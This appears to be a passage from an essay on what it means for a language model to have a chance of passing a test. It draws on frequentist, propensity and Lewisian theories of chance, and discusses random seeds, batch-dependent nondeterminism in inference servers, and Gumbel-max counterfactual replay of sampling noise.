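Hájek argues that a hyperfinite series avoids several of the problems with the endless series but still fails. Its runs are even further from anything real, because it continues after run 1, run 2, run 3 and every other ordinary run. Its pass rate could also still be wrong, and the new numbers make this problem worse. If a model has a 0.9 chance of passing, the chance that all *N* runs fail is 0.1ᴺ, which is infinitesimal but greater than 0. A defender can therefore no longer say that a series with the wrong frequency has no chance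 of happening.

### A tendency in the set-up

If no series of runs makes the 0.9 true, perhaps the model and its surroundings do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and on propensity accounts a model can likewise have a tendency to pass that it never shows. Peirce attributed a die's tendency to land a certain way to the die itself, while Karl Popper, who developed the idea in the 1950s, attributed it to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. Popper's version suits models better, since a pass chance depends on the prompt, the sampler and the marking as well as the weights.

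The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a distinction from Donald Gillies that gives two ways to understand the 0.9. On a single-case theory, the set-up has a tendency of strength 0.9 to produce a pass on each run. On a long-run theory, it has a tendency to produce passes about 90% of the time over many runs, and the 0.9 doesn't measure how strong that tendency is. For example, a fair die has a weak tendency to land on three on a single-case theory, but on a long-run theory it has a very strong tendency to land on three about a sixth of the time over many rolls.

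The long-run theory has trouble explaining what "very strong" means. We can treat a thousand runs as one big experiment, which succeeds if the pass rate falls within 0.03 of 0.9. The model has a 0.999 chance of succeeding, and this looks like a single-case propensity of the big experiment. If single-case propensities make sense for a thousand runs, it is hard to see why they wouldn't for one. Popper's early version avoided finite series by using limiting frequencies, but critics think this brings it too close to von Mises's theory.

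Critics usually complain that the idea of a single-case propensity is empty. Christopher Hitchcock wrote that calling a property a propensity "does little to indicate just what this property is". Elliott Sober compared such accounts to that of Molière's doctor, who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Ronald Giere, who defended single-case propensities, thought of them as physical magnitudes like electric charge. Experiments showed that charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel, but Hitchcock doubts that any experiment could show that propensities obey the rules of probability.

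Whatever propensities are, they make it easy to say what is true of a rerun that never happens. In the nearest possible worlds where the model runs again, it has the same weights, prompt and sampler, and so the same tendency to pass. If that tendency is 0.9, it is true that the rerun would have a 0.9 chance of passing. But the same tendency can lead to a pass or a failure, so there is no fact about whether the rerun would pass.

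### Chances from everything that happens

Lewis wanted chances without hidden tendencies. *Humean Supervenience debugged* (Lewis, 2010; first published in 1994) defends the view that the whole truth about a world like ours depends on how local qualities are arranged in space and time. Lewis had once called chance the "one big bad bug" in this view, because two worlds could seemingly contain exactly the same events yet differ in how likely those events were.

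His solution was to take the chances from the laws that best summarize everything that happens. A complete list of every radioactive decay would be very informative but far too long. A law that gives each kind of atom a probability of decaying within an hour is much shorter, and it fits the facts well if it makes the actual decays fairly probable.

This solves much of the problem of the model that never runs. A very rare kind of atom can have a chance of decaying because the law that covers many kinds of atom also gives the rare one a probability. Similarly, if a sampler draws on quantum noise, its chances come from laws that also cover enormous numbers of events outside the sampler. Carl Hoefer's 2007 version also allows chances for things that no law of nature mentions, such as whether trains run on time, so it could include the pass rates of models directly.

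The most serious objection, which frequentists also face, is that what happens may be a misleading guide to the chances. A coin can land heads nine times in ten tosses even if its chance of heads isn't 90%. Likewise, if all the events of one kind in the history of the universe happened to be unusual, the best summary would give the wrong chance.

Lewis's Principal Principle raises a related puzzle. Under this principle, people who know the chance of an event, and have no better information, should be exactly that confident that it will happen. Suppose the best law about a noise source gives each bit a ½ chance of being 1, and most of the bits it will ever produce are still to come. The law gives a tiny chance to a future in which nearly all of them are 1s. But in that future, a different law would give the best summary of the bits. Someone who knows the true law can therefore rule out that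 future, yet by the principle they should give it a tiny probability.

Lewis's repair was to match confidence in an event to its chance *given* that the law is true. Finn (2014) argues in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged* that Lewis didn't solve the problem, and Vranas argues in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?* that there might never have been a contradiction. The puzzle makes little practical difference to a single test, because even a hundred surprising failures would hardly affect a summary of every noise source in the universe. It could matter more on a version like Hoefer's if the model's own runs were most of the evidence for its pass chance.

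For the same reason, adding one rerun to history would leave the best summary unchanged. The rerun would have the same 0.9 chance of passing in all the nearest worlds, but the summary doesn't determine its outcome either.

### A chance that follows from the weights

Nobody can open a coin and find a number inside that gives its chance of heads. A language model is unusual because its token probabilities determine its pass chance on any test in which it only writes text. If *x* is the prompt, then

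pass chance = Σ P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where the sum covers every complete text w₁ … wₙ that would pass.

The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings fix every number in this formula, and the marking rule fixes which texts to include. So the formula has a definite value even if the model has never run on the test, and even though the sum is too long to work out. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of a thousand tokens.

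To see how the formula works, suppose a model first chooses between two plans, and its chance of passing depends on which one it chooses.

| Plan | Chance of picking it | Chance of then passing | Picks it and passes | Picks it and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Either | 1 | | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The model's pass chance is 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90. The 0.95 and the 0.7 are also sums, over all the ways the model could carry out each plan. Once the model has picked plan B, its chance of passing drops to 0.7, but a rerun from the beginning would again have a 0.90 chance.

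A pass chance also depends on the sampling settings. Suppose the model names its plan with a single token at a temperature of 1. If an engineer lowers the temperature to 0.5 for that token only, the probability of plan A rises from 0.8 to about 0.94, and the pass chance rises from 0.90 to about 0.935. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks plan A, and its pass chance is 0.95. The sampling settings are therefore part of what makes it true that the model has a 0.90 chance of passing.

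The formula also partly answers Hitchcock's complaint, because for a language model we can describe in detail which property of the set-up gives it a 0.90 chance of passing. Not every number in the example is a plausible propensity, though. Of the runs that pass, plan A should account for 0.76/0.90, or about 84%. Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that reversed probabilities like this one can't be propensities. Although picking plan A gives the model some tendency to pass, a pass has no tendency to have come from plan A. The 84% is better understood as how confident someone should be that the model picked plan A if they know only that the run passed.

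### From a number in a program to a chance

A sceptic could say that the 0.8 for plan A is just a number in a computer's memory. In a way that is true, because plan A's chance depends on how the sampler uses the network's scores as well as on the scores themselves. At a temperature of 0, the network still produces the scores that gave plan A a probability of 0.8, but the model picks plan A every time.

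A sampler can pick a plan by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and choosing plan A if the number is below 0.8. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, plan A has a 0.8 chance. But if a fault makes every draw 0.9, the model always picks plan B, even though the threshold in the program is still 0.8. Plan A's chance therefore depends on both the weights, which set the threshold, and the source of random numbers, which determines how likely the draw is to fall below it.

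So the pass chance of 0.90 is an objective chance if the draws are objectively chancy. An account of chance then needs to cover only the draws, because the rest is arithmetic. Suppose the draws come from quantum noise in which each bit has a ½ chance of being 1. A propensity theorist can say that the source has an equal tendency to produce a 0 or a 1, and a follower of Lewis can say that the ½ belongs to the best summary of events. They disagree about what the ½ is, but both can use the formula to calculate 0.90 from it.

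Most samplers use pseudorandom numbers, which a seed fixes in advance. Lewis thought that a deterministic world has no chances strictly between 0 and 1. Barry Loewer disagrees, because he thinks the best summary can also include probabilities for how things start out, as it does in the physics of gases. If those probabilities extend to how a computer gets its seed, 0.90 might be an objective chance for an ordinary sampler too. Otherwise, 0.90 is still the correct value of the formula, but it describes the program and not how likely this particular run is to pass.

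### When the run depends on something else

When a model uses tools, its token probabilities alone don't determine the pass chance. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of everything the model writes and of every response it gets from the tools, and the weights fix only the probabilities of what the model writes.

Some tools make no difference. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, so that response has a probability of 1. But suppose that plan A uses a booking website that is up 90% of the time, and that the plan fails whenever the site is down. If the 0.95 applies only when the site is up, the pass chance is

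0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.824.

If the owner then redesigns the site and plan A works only half the time, the pass chance falls to 0.54, even though the model hasn't changed.

It is also hard to say whether 90% is the right figure, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man's probability of living to 80, which may differ depending on whether we consider him as a man, a non-smoker or a philosophy professor. Similarly, the site might be up 99% of the time on weekdays and 80% of the time on Sundays. The pass chance would then be about 0.89 on a weekday and 0.75 on a Sunday, but "if the model ran again" doesn't specify the day.

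Steeger discusses a similar problem with a dart player who improves with practice, so that no single probability applies to all her throws. The answer is to imagine a series of throws with her skill fixed at one level. Testers can actually fix the website's behavior by giving the agent a saved copy that always responds the same way. The pass chance then depends only on the model and its sampler again, but it is the chance of passing on the copy, which may differ from the live site.

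A user's behavior is harder to hold fixed across runs. If a second language model plays the user, its weights and sampling settings determine the probability of each reply. If the user is a person, no program specifies those probabilities, and she may remember what went wrong last time, so the runs may not be independent. A propensity theorist might say that she has a definite tendency to give each reply, but nobody could check this with a formula like the one for the model.

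A claim about the chance can still be true when some of these details are unsettled. Suppose the facts settle only that the booking site would be up at least 90% of the time, so the pass chance could be anywhere from 0.824 to 0.90. It is then true that the rerun would have at least a 0.8 chance of passing, but indeterminate whether it would have a 0.9 chance.

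## Does fixing the random seed settle what a rerun would do?

Most samplers take their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. The generator keeps an internal state and updates it by a fixed rule each time it produces a number. The seed sets the first state, so it also fixes every number that follows.

A very small generator shows how this works. Its state is a whole number from 0 to 15, and its rule is

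new state = (5 × old state + 3) mod 16,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. Dividing the new state by 16 gives a draw between 0 and 1. A seed of 12 leads to the states 15 and 14, and so to the draws 0.9375 and 0.875.

The earlier model picks plan A with a 0.8 chance, and passes 95% of the time with plan A and 70% with plan B. In a simplified version, the first random draw determines the plan and the second determines whether the run passes. With a seed of 12, the first draw is above 0.8, so the model picks plan B, and the second is above 0.7, so the run fails. With a seed of 3, the draws are 0.125 and 0.8125, so the model picks plan A and passes.

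These results are true even if nobody runs the model, just as two large numbers have a definite product even if nobody multiplies them. The same goes for a real language model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a model's output as a sample from a distribution until someone sets the generator's state. Once that state, the weights, the text so far, the sampling method and the details of the arithmetic are all fixed, they determine the output. They prove this token by token. Two copies of a model with the same text and generator state compute the same probabilities, get the same draw and pick the same token, so they start the next step with the same text and state.

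"If the model ran with seed 43, it would pass" is a claim about the result of a calculation, even if nobody ever does it. A real computer might have a memory fault halfway through, and Hájek could say that even this tiny chance makes the counterfactual false. But there would still be a fact about whether the program, carried out correctly, produces a passing answer from seed 43.

Seeds also solve the puzzle about the hundred identical copies that nobody runs. If the copies have seeds 1 to 100, there is a correct list of which would have passed. The seeds also explain why one copy would have failed and another would have passed, so there is no need to posit primitive counterfacts.

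### Which seed would the rerun use?

"If the model ran again" doesn't mention a seed. The seed in the nearest worlds depends on where the program gets it.

| Source of the seed | Seed in the nearest worlds | Would the rerun pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed default | The same as before | Yes, if the first run passed |
| The computer's clock | Depends on the exact starting time | Determinate only if the starting time is |
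| Quantum noise | Could be any seed | No fact, unless there are primitive counterfacts |

The first case is common. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models, and vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives its default seed as 0. Separate launches therefore produce the same results, even at temperatures above 0, as long as nothing else changes. Suppose an engineer launches vLLM, runs a test once and closes the program after the model passes. In the nearest worlds where she does this again, the seed is still 0, so the model would pass again. But it would pass only because it would repeat exactly the same run, and a model that passes with seed 0 but fails with nearly every other seed would also pass again.

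If the seed comes from the clock, "again" doesn't specify the exact starting time, and starting a microsecond later could give a different seed and a different result. If some of the nearest starting times lead to a failure, "it would pass" is false on Lewis's theory and indeterminate on Stalnaker's. The case is like Hájek's glass with one tough spot, since the sentence about the glass doesn't specify where something would strike it. The engineer could fix the problem by naming a seed, which she couldn't do for a coin.

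People who ask whether a model would pass again usually want to know how it would do with other seeds, not in a replay with the same seed.

### Counting seeds instead of reruns

The small generator has only sixteen seeds, so we can check them all. Only seed 12 leads to a failure, so 15/16 of the seeds lead to a pass. A generator with a 32-bit seed has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible seeds. Nobody is likely to try them all on a serious test, but each one leads to either a pass or a failure, so the share that lead to a pass is a definite fraction even if the model never runs.

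This helps frequentists, because the share of seeds that pass is a frequency that doesn't require an endless series of runs. It always exists, doesn't depend on the order of the runs, and can't be skewed by luck, because it is just the number of passing seeds divided by the total. The claim "If someone ran the model once with each seed, 15 of the 16 runs would pass" is true even though nobody has made that series of runs.

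The share differs from the pass chance of 0.90 in the earlier formula because sixteen seeds can't produce draws fine enough to match it. With 2³² seeds and a good generator, the two figures would normally agree to within about 0.00001. For a rare event, though, the share can be zero even when the formula gives it some probability. Each seed produces only one text from a given prompt, and there are vastly more possible texts than seeds, so almost every text to which the formula gives some probability comes from no seed. If the formula gives a disastrous answer a chance of one in a trillion, probably no seed produces it. In that case, it is true that the model wouldn't give that answer, whichever seed it used.

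The share of seeds that produce an outcome is a good guide to what to expect only if each seed should get equal weight. Gallow gives a counterexample in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*. A casino's slot machine uses a pseudorandom generator, and about one seed in a thousand makes it pay out on the 300th pull. The owners chose six possible seeds at random, exactly one of which makes the machine pay out then, and rolled a die to pick one of the six. Counting all the seeds gives a probability of 1/1000, but the die gives 1/6. Anyone who knew that 6,000 machines were set up this way should expect about 1,000 of them to pay out on that pull, not six.

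A model might pass a test with 90% of all seeds, but a developer could try a hundred seeds and publish one that passes. Anyone who reruns the model with that seed and keeps everything else the same should expect it to pass. The model still passes with 90% of all seeds, but that figure is no longer a good guide to this rerun.

Gallow draws a defence of equal weights from the method of arbitrary functions, a tradition going back to Henri Poincaré. Whether a roulette wheel stops on black or red depends on how fast the croupier spins it, and a slightly faster spin can change the colour. Almost any smooth spread of speeds therefore gives black a probability of about ½. With a good generator, the seeds that lead to failure are scattered in much the same way. If the seed is the time in microseconds and the run could start at any point within a given second, there are a million possible seeds, and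 about 90% of them should lead to a pass. The probability of a pass should then also be about 90%, even if some parts of that second are more likely than others.

The defence doesn't work when people choose seeds by habit. vLLM uses 0 by default, and its documentation uses 42 in an example. If people nearly always use one of two seeds, the probability of passing could be close to 0, ½ or 1, whatever share of all seeds would pass.

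A frequentist can therefore reduce the 0.9 to a count of seeds plus an assumption about how somebody picks one. That assumption is about probability, so the count doesn't explain probability entirely in other terms. But the frequentist has to assume much less than with the endless series. A tester can avoid the assumption by reporting only how many seeds from 1 to 1,000 lead to a pass.

A fixed seed settles what a rerun would do only if everything else also stays fixed. A seed can't keep a website unchanged, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, or stop a tool from timing out. The share of seeds that produce a given behavior is a definite number only for a particular prompt, software version, and set of tool responses.

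### The same seed, a different answer

Users of hosted models often find that the output varies even when they fix every setting they can see. *CoRun* (2026) describes servers that give different tokens for the same prompt with the same sampling settings and seed. Horace He identified the main cause in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Horace He added eight numbers that should total exactly 0 in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

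Many people blamed differences between reruns on the graphics processors that run language models. These chips do thousands of additions at once, and their order could depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Horace He found that this isn't what happens when a language model generates text. When he multiplied the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on such a chip, he got exactly the same result every time.

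The order of addition changes with the size of the batch. A server saves time by processing requests from several users together in a batch, and its low-level routines, called kernels, split up long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. That number depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model, even though none of their text gets into the prompt.

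He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". When he replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

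Rounding can change which token a model samples even when no two tokens are nearly tied, because the random draw may land very close to the boundary between two tokens. This is rare for any one token but more likely over a long run. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 for each token, an agent that wrote 10,000 tokens would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one different token, and everything after that could change.

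Mixture-of-experts models can depend on the rest of the batch in another way. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of sub-networks can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the time.

Developers quickly adopted He's solution, though mostly as an option. The same month, LMSYS described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) how it had added batch-invariant kernels to SGLang, another open-source program for running models. LMSYS also let users give each request its own seed, so that the same input and seed always produce the same sample, even at temperatures above 0. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging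 and reproducibility.

vLLM has a similar option. An early version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required recent NVIDIA chips, but the current version also covers older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel, and lists dozens of models that work with it. The feature is still in beta and users have to turn it on. Even then, vLLM promises the same output only on the same hardware and the same version of the software.

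The main obstacle to deterministic output is lost speed. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can cut a server's total throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch has to use the slower kernels too. *CoRun* offers a faster method, which keeps most of the ordinary kernels and pads batches to a constant shape. In October 2026, *God Does Not Play Dice* made batch invariance a test that AI-written kernels have to pass. It also describes batches that vary as a normal part of running language models, so a seed alone still doesn't fix the output of an ordinary hosted model.

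Suppose an engineer nearly sent a prompt with seed 43 to a hosted model last Tuesday. Other people's requests reached the server at particular moments that day, and the nearest worlds where she sends hers keep those requests the same. If the server is deterministic and she specifies exactly when her request would have arrived, there is a fact about what answer she would have got, even if nobody kept the logs. "Around noon" may be too vague to determine one answer, because the requests batched with hers would depend on the exact moment it arrived.

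If the provider had already shut the model down, there would be no real traffic to hold fixed, so the two engineers who argued about the rerun would have to specify how busy the server would have been as well as which seed it would have used. With batch-invariant kernels, they would need to specify only the seed, the hardware and the software version.

### Is the pass chance only ignorance?

If the seed and the server's load determine the result, it is unclear what it means to say the model has a 0.9 chance of passing. Perhaps the 0.9 only describes the uncertainty of people who don't know the seed or the load. Popper and Lewis both held that a deterministic world has no chances except 0 and 1. Schaffer's *Deterministic Chance?* (2007) defends this view, and Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) sets out the arguments for it before rejecting them.

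One of Schaffer's arguments uses Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties confidence to chance. Suppose the seed is already set to 43 and seed 43 leads to a pass. Someone who knew the laws of nature and everything that had happened so far could work out that the model would pass and be certain of it, so the chance of passing must be 1. Another argument is that an outcome can have a chance above 0 only if it could happen given the same laws and history. Here the history includes seed 43, which makes a failure impossible, so the chance of failure is 0.

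Diaconis and colleagues built a machine that makes this view attractive. It tosses a coin so precisely that the coin always lands the same way up as it started. These tosses seem to involve no chance, yet someone tossing a coin by hand might happen to give it exactly the same speed and spin. Likewise, a deliberate replay with seed 43 and a "random" run that happens to get seed 43 carry out the same calculation.

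Glynn replies that an event can have different chances at different levels of description. He imagines crossing two pea plants that each carry one dominant and one recessive gene for both shape and colour. Mendel's laws give each offspring a 0.25 chance of having two matching genes for each trait, whether or not the particles in the peas behave deterministically. Similarly, the model can have a 0.9 chance of passing given its weights, prompt and temperature, and a chance of 1 given the seed and the load as well.

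Emery's *Chance and Determinism* shows how someone who accepts such chances can keep the link between chance and possibility. They can say that an outcome with some chance must be possible given the same laws and large-scale history, though the small details may differ. A failure is possible in this sense if a different seed would have led to one.

Emery thinks the best case for chances in a deterministic world is that they explain things. A gas spreads through a box because almost all arrangements of its particles lead to that result, which makes it extremely likely. Our ignorance of the seeds can't explain why a model passes about 900 of 1,000 runs, just as nobody's ignorance makes the gas spread. Opponents can answer that the program and the actual seeds explain every result without any chances.

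Gallow takes a middle position, on which a chance in a deterministic system combines how the system works with how confident a reasonable person would be about its starting conditions before having any evidence about them. The workings of the system explain the results, and the confidence shows that they were to be expected. Chances therefore reflect more than ignorance. A casino, for example, can't excuse a loaded die by saying that nobody knew about it. This account suits a sampler well. The number of seeds that lead to a pass is a fact about the program, but how much weight to give each seed depends partly on what a person can reasonably expect.

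Both sides reject the argument that there is no fact about a rerun, but for different reasons. Hájek argued that if there were a fact about how an untossed coin would land, the toss wouldn't be chancy. If determinism rules out chance, his argument doesn't apply to an ordinary sampler with a given seed and load, because the outcome isn't chancy. Questions about a rerun can still lack an answer, but only because they leave out the seed, the load or some other detail.

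If determinism allows chance, the model can have a real 0.9 chance of passing even though there is a fact about what it would do with each seed. Hájek could still argue that because the model has a chance of failing, it is false that it would pass. But the same argument would imply that "it would pass with seed 43" is false, even though anyone with the weights and enough computing power could show that it is true. To avoid that, he would have to say that 0.9 is no longer the relevant chance once the seed is specified. Whether "it would pass" is true would then depend on how fully the speaker describes the rerun.

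Both sides agree about a program that takes its seed from truly random noise. If all seeds are equally likely and 90% of them lead to a pass, the rerun has a real 0.9 chance of passing until the noise produces a seed. Once the program has the seed, the seed determines the result. But if the rerun never happens, the program never gets a seed, and asking which one it would have got is like asking how an untossed coin would have landed.

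## Can the same randomness be replayed under a different prompt?

A seed can settle what a model would do with the same prompt and the same random numbers. Engineers often want to know what would happen if they changed the prompt but kept the random numbers. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, A, B or C, and only B passes. An engineer has an old prompt and a clearer new one, which give these probabilities:

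| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New prompt | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

She runs the model with the old prompt, and it writes A and fails. She then says, "With the same random draws, it would have passed if I had used the new prompt."

People say similar things about bets. Someone who turns down a bet on heads and then sees the coin land heads will say they would have won. They keep the toss as it was and change only the bet. But the bet doesn't affect how the coin lands, whereas the prompt affects which token the model writes. To judge the engineer's claim, we need to know how the prompt and the random numbers together determine the token.

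### Output as a function of prompt and noise

A structural causal model, a tool developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes a system with equations that calculate each quantity from its causes and some random noise. For a language model, the main equation is

output = f(prompt, noise),

where *f* includes both the weights and the sampling method. All the randomness is in the noise, so one prompt and one set of noise values give exactly one output. The engineer can then test her claim in three steps:

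1. Infer the noise from what happened. If nobody saved it, work out which noise values could have produced the output and how probable each is.
2. Replace the old prompt with the new one.
3. Recompute the output with the same noise.

Running the model again with the new prompt doesn't show what would have happened if the first run had used that prompt. The new run would use fresh noise, so it would pass with probability 0.6 whatever happened on the first run. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain the difference using Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. The first level covers patterns in data, the second the effects of changing something, and the third what would have happened in a particular past case. A fresh run belongs to the second level, and the engineer's claim belongs to the third.

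A medical example makes the difference easier to see. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, ask whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. A trial can show how many similar patients survive with that treatment, but the answer for this patient must also account for what the death may reveal about them.

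### Two samplers with the same probabilities

Now suppose the first run had written B and passed. The new prompt makes B twice as likely, but whether the model would also have passed with that prompt still depends on how the sampler uses its noise.

One common method is the one that chose between two plans earlier, by drawing a single number between 0 and 1. Here each token gets a slice of that range as wide as its probability. In the order A, B, C, the slices are:

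| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| New prompt | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |

If the draw was 0.75, the model writes B with the old prompt and C with the new one. The better prompt would have turned this pass into a failure, because B's slice grew but also moved, so it no longer includes 0.75.

The Gumbel-max method gives every token its own noise. For each token, the sampler draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 and calculates

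g = −ln(−ln u),

which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. It adds *g* to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token then wins exactly as often as its probability requires.

To see why, imagine that each token has an alarm clock that goes off at a random time, and that the first to ring wins. More probable tokens have faster clocks, so a token twice as probable as another has a clock twice as likely to ring first. Taking logarithms turns the earliest ring into the highest total.

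Suppose the draws were 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. The totals are then:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise *g* | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Total with the old prompt | −0.88 | 0.30 | −0.94 |
| Total with the new prompt | −2.49 | 0.99 | −0.53 |
| Change | −1.61 | +0.69 | +0.41 |

B wins both times, and any noise that made it win with the old prompt would also make it win with the new one. Because the noise stays the same, each total changes only by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. The change is ln(0.6/0.3) = ln 2 for B, ln(0.3/0.2) = ln 1.5 for C and ln(0.1/0.5) = −ln 5 for A. B already had the highest total and its total rises the most, so it remains the highest.

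### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome *i* happened, and a change turns each probability *p* into *p*′. A sampler is counterfactually stable if the outcome could have been *j* instead only when

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

A stable sampler switches only to an outcome whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original outcome's. The factors here are 2 for B, 1.5 for C and 0.2 for A, so a stable sampler that gave B must give B again. The slicing method breaks this rule by switching to C. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, slicing even switches to an outcome that the change made less likely, although the original outcome was as likely as before.

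Stability is appealing, but no amount of data could show that a sampler has it. With fresh noise on every run, both methods give B 30% of the time under the old prompt and 60% under the new one. They differ only in how they pair outcomes across the two prompts when the noise is the same.

This also matters for the run that failed by writing A. If nobody saved the noise, the chance that it would have passed with the new prompt depends on the sampler:

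| Sampler | Chance that the failed run would have passed |
|---|---|
| Slices in the order A, C, B | 0.2 |
| Gumbel-max | about 0.56 |
| Slices in the order A, B, C | 0.8 |

With slices, an output of A means the draw was between 0 and 0.5. In the order A, B, C, the new slice for B covers 0.1 to 0.5, which is 80% of that range. In the order A, C, B, it covers only the part above 0.4, which is 20%.

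With Gumbel-max, about 0.56 of the noise that gave A gives B under the new prompt. B must win with probability 0.6 under the new prompt, and the 0.3 that gave B before still does. C wins under both prompts with probability 1/(1 + 2.5 + 2) ≈ 0.182, where 2.5 and 2 are the highest ratios of A's and B's probabilities to C's under either prompt. The rest of C's original 0.2, about 0.018, switches to B. The remaining 0.282 of B's probability must come from the 0.5 that gave A, and 0.282/0.5 ≈ 0.56.

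Other samplers could give any figure from 0.2 to 1. The minimum is 0.2 because A and C together have a probability of only 0.4 with the new prompt, so they can account for at most 0.4 of the 0.5 that gave A.

Ravfogel and colleagues give a reason for preferring Gumbel-max. Suppose a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score and picks the highest total. If there are more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise produces the softmax probabilities. This doesn't rule out samplers that work differently, such as one that slices the interval. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other stable methods exist and that they chose Gumbel-max partly because of precedent.

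For a deployed model, we can find out which method is right by reading the sampler's code. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library that many language models use, is a version of Gumbel-max. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that this removes the guarantee of stability.

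### Captain Maeve and the Louvre in Rome

Chatzi and colleagues built a Gumbel-max sampler for two small open models to find out how a story about Captain Lyra would have gone if she had been named Maeve. Their program saves the state of the random number generator at every token. After someone edits the text, it restores those states, so each later position gets the same noise as before.

Maeve's story differed from Lyra's within a few words when the noise was fresh, but with the original noise the two were almost identical until the captain sighted the Golden Isle. Lyra then lost everything she loved, while Maeve wished for her lost sweetheart and got him back. Removing "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the last few words of her story. The replays therefore show how much each edit changed the story with that noise.

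The researchers also changed single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions and regenerated the text that followed. The new text was closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they drew fresh noise. This was also true of a sampler that divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens, though its replays were less similar to the originals than those of Gumbel-max. The similarity therefore depends partly on the sampling method.

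That matters for another of their experiments, in which Llama 3 invented census records and the researchers changed people's sex. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men, although men and women had equal median incomes in the original records. The number of people whose income would have stayed the same depends on the sampler, but the average effect of the change doesn't, because fresh samples could also be used to estimate it.

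Ravfogel and colleagues worked on texts whose noise nobody had saved. Their method randomly draws noise that would have produced the same text. For each token in the text, it draws the highest total (score plus noise), draws lower totals for the other tokens the model could have chosen, and subtracts the scores to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different answers.

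Researchers have also replayed the same randomness to test changes to the model instead of the prompt. One edit was supposed to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome. They replayed 75 sentences that had put the museum in Paris, and only 54.6% of the new versions put it in Rome. Some also changed unrelated details, such as who founded the museum and when. In another test, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about a squash player when it was replayed on a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. If the replays had used new randomness, it would be hard to tell whether that or the change to the model had caused such differences.

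Oberst and Sontag found that a replay is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, their method predicted that a new treatment policy would have saved many who had died, but the policy was worse than the one it replaced. The probabilities had been learned from records that left out blood sugar. This problem doesn't arise for language models that only write text, because their exact probabilities can be computed from their weights.

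### Giving two models the same luck

Corvelo Benz and colleagues use shared noise to compare models. If two identical copies of a model share their noise, they give the same answers, so a tester can see at once that neither is better. Sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed for a reliable comparison by up to 75% for similar models, but made almost no difference for very different ones.

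Shared noise can also change a ranking. In one of their examples, three models each answer two questions. Each question has two possible answers, and a judge prefers one of them. A model wins a comparison if it gives the preferred answer and the other model doesn't.

| Model | Chance of the preferred answer, question 1 | Chance, question 2 | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
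| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 1, which has the highest average chance of giving the preferred answer (0.70), ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise. A model can beat a stronger one by luck when the noise is separate, but with shared noise and a stable sampler, the model less likely to give the preferred answer to a question never wins that question.

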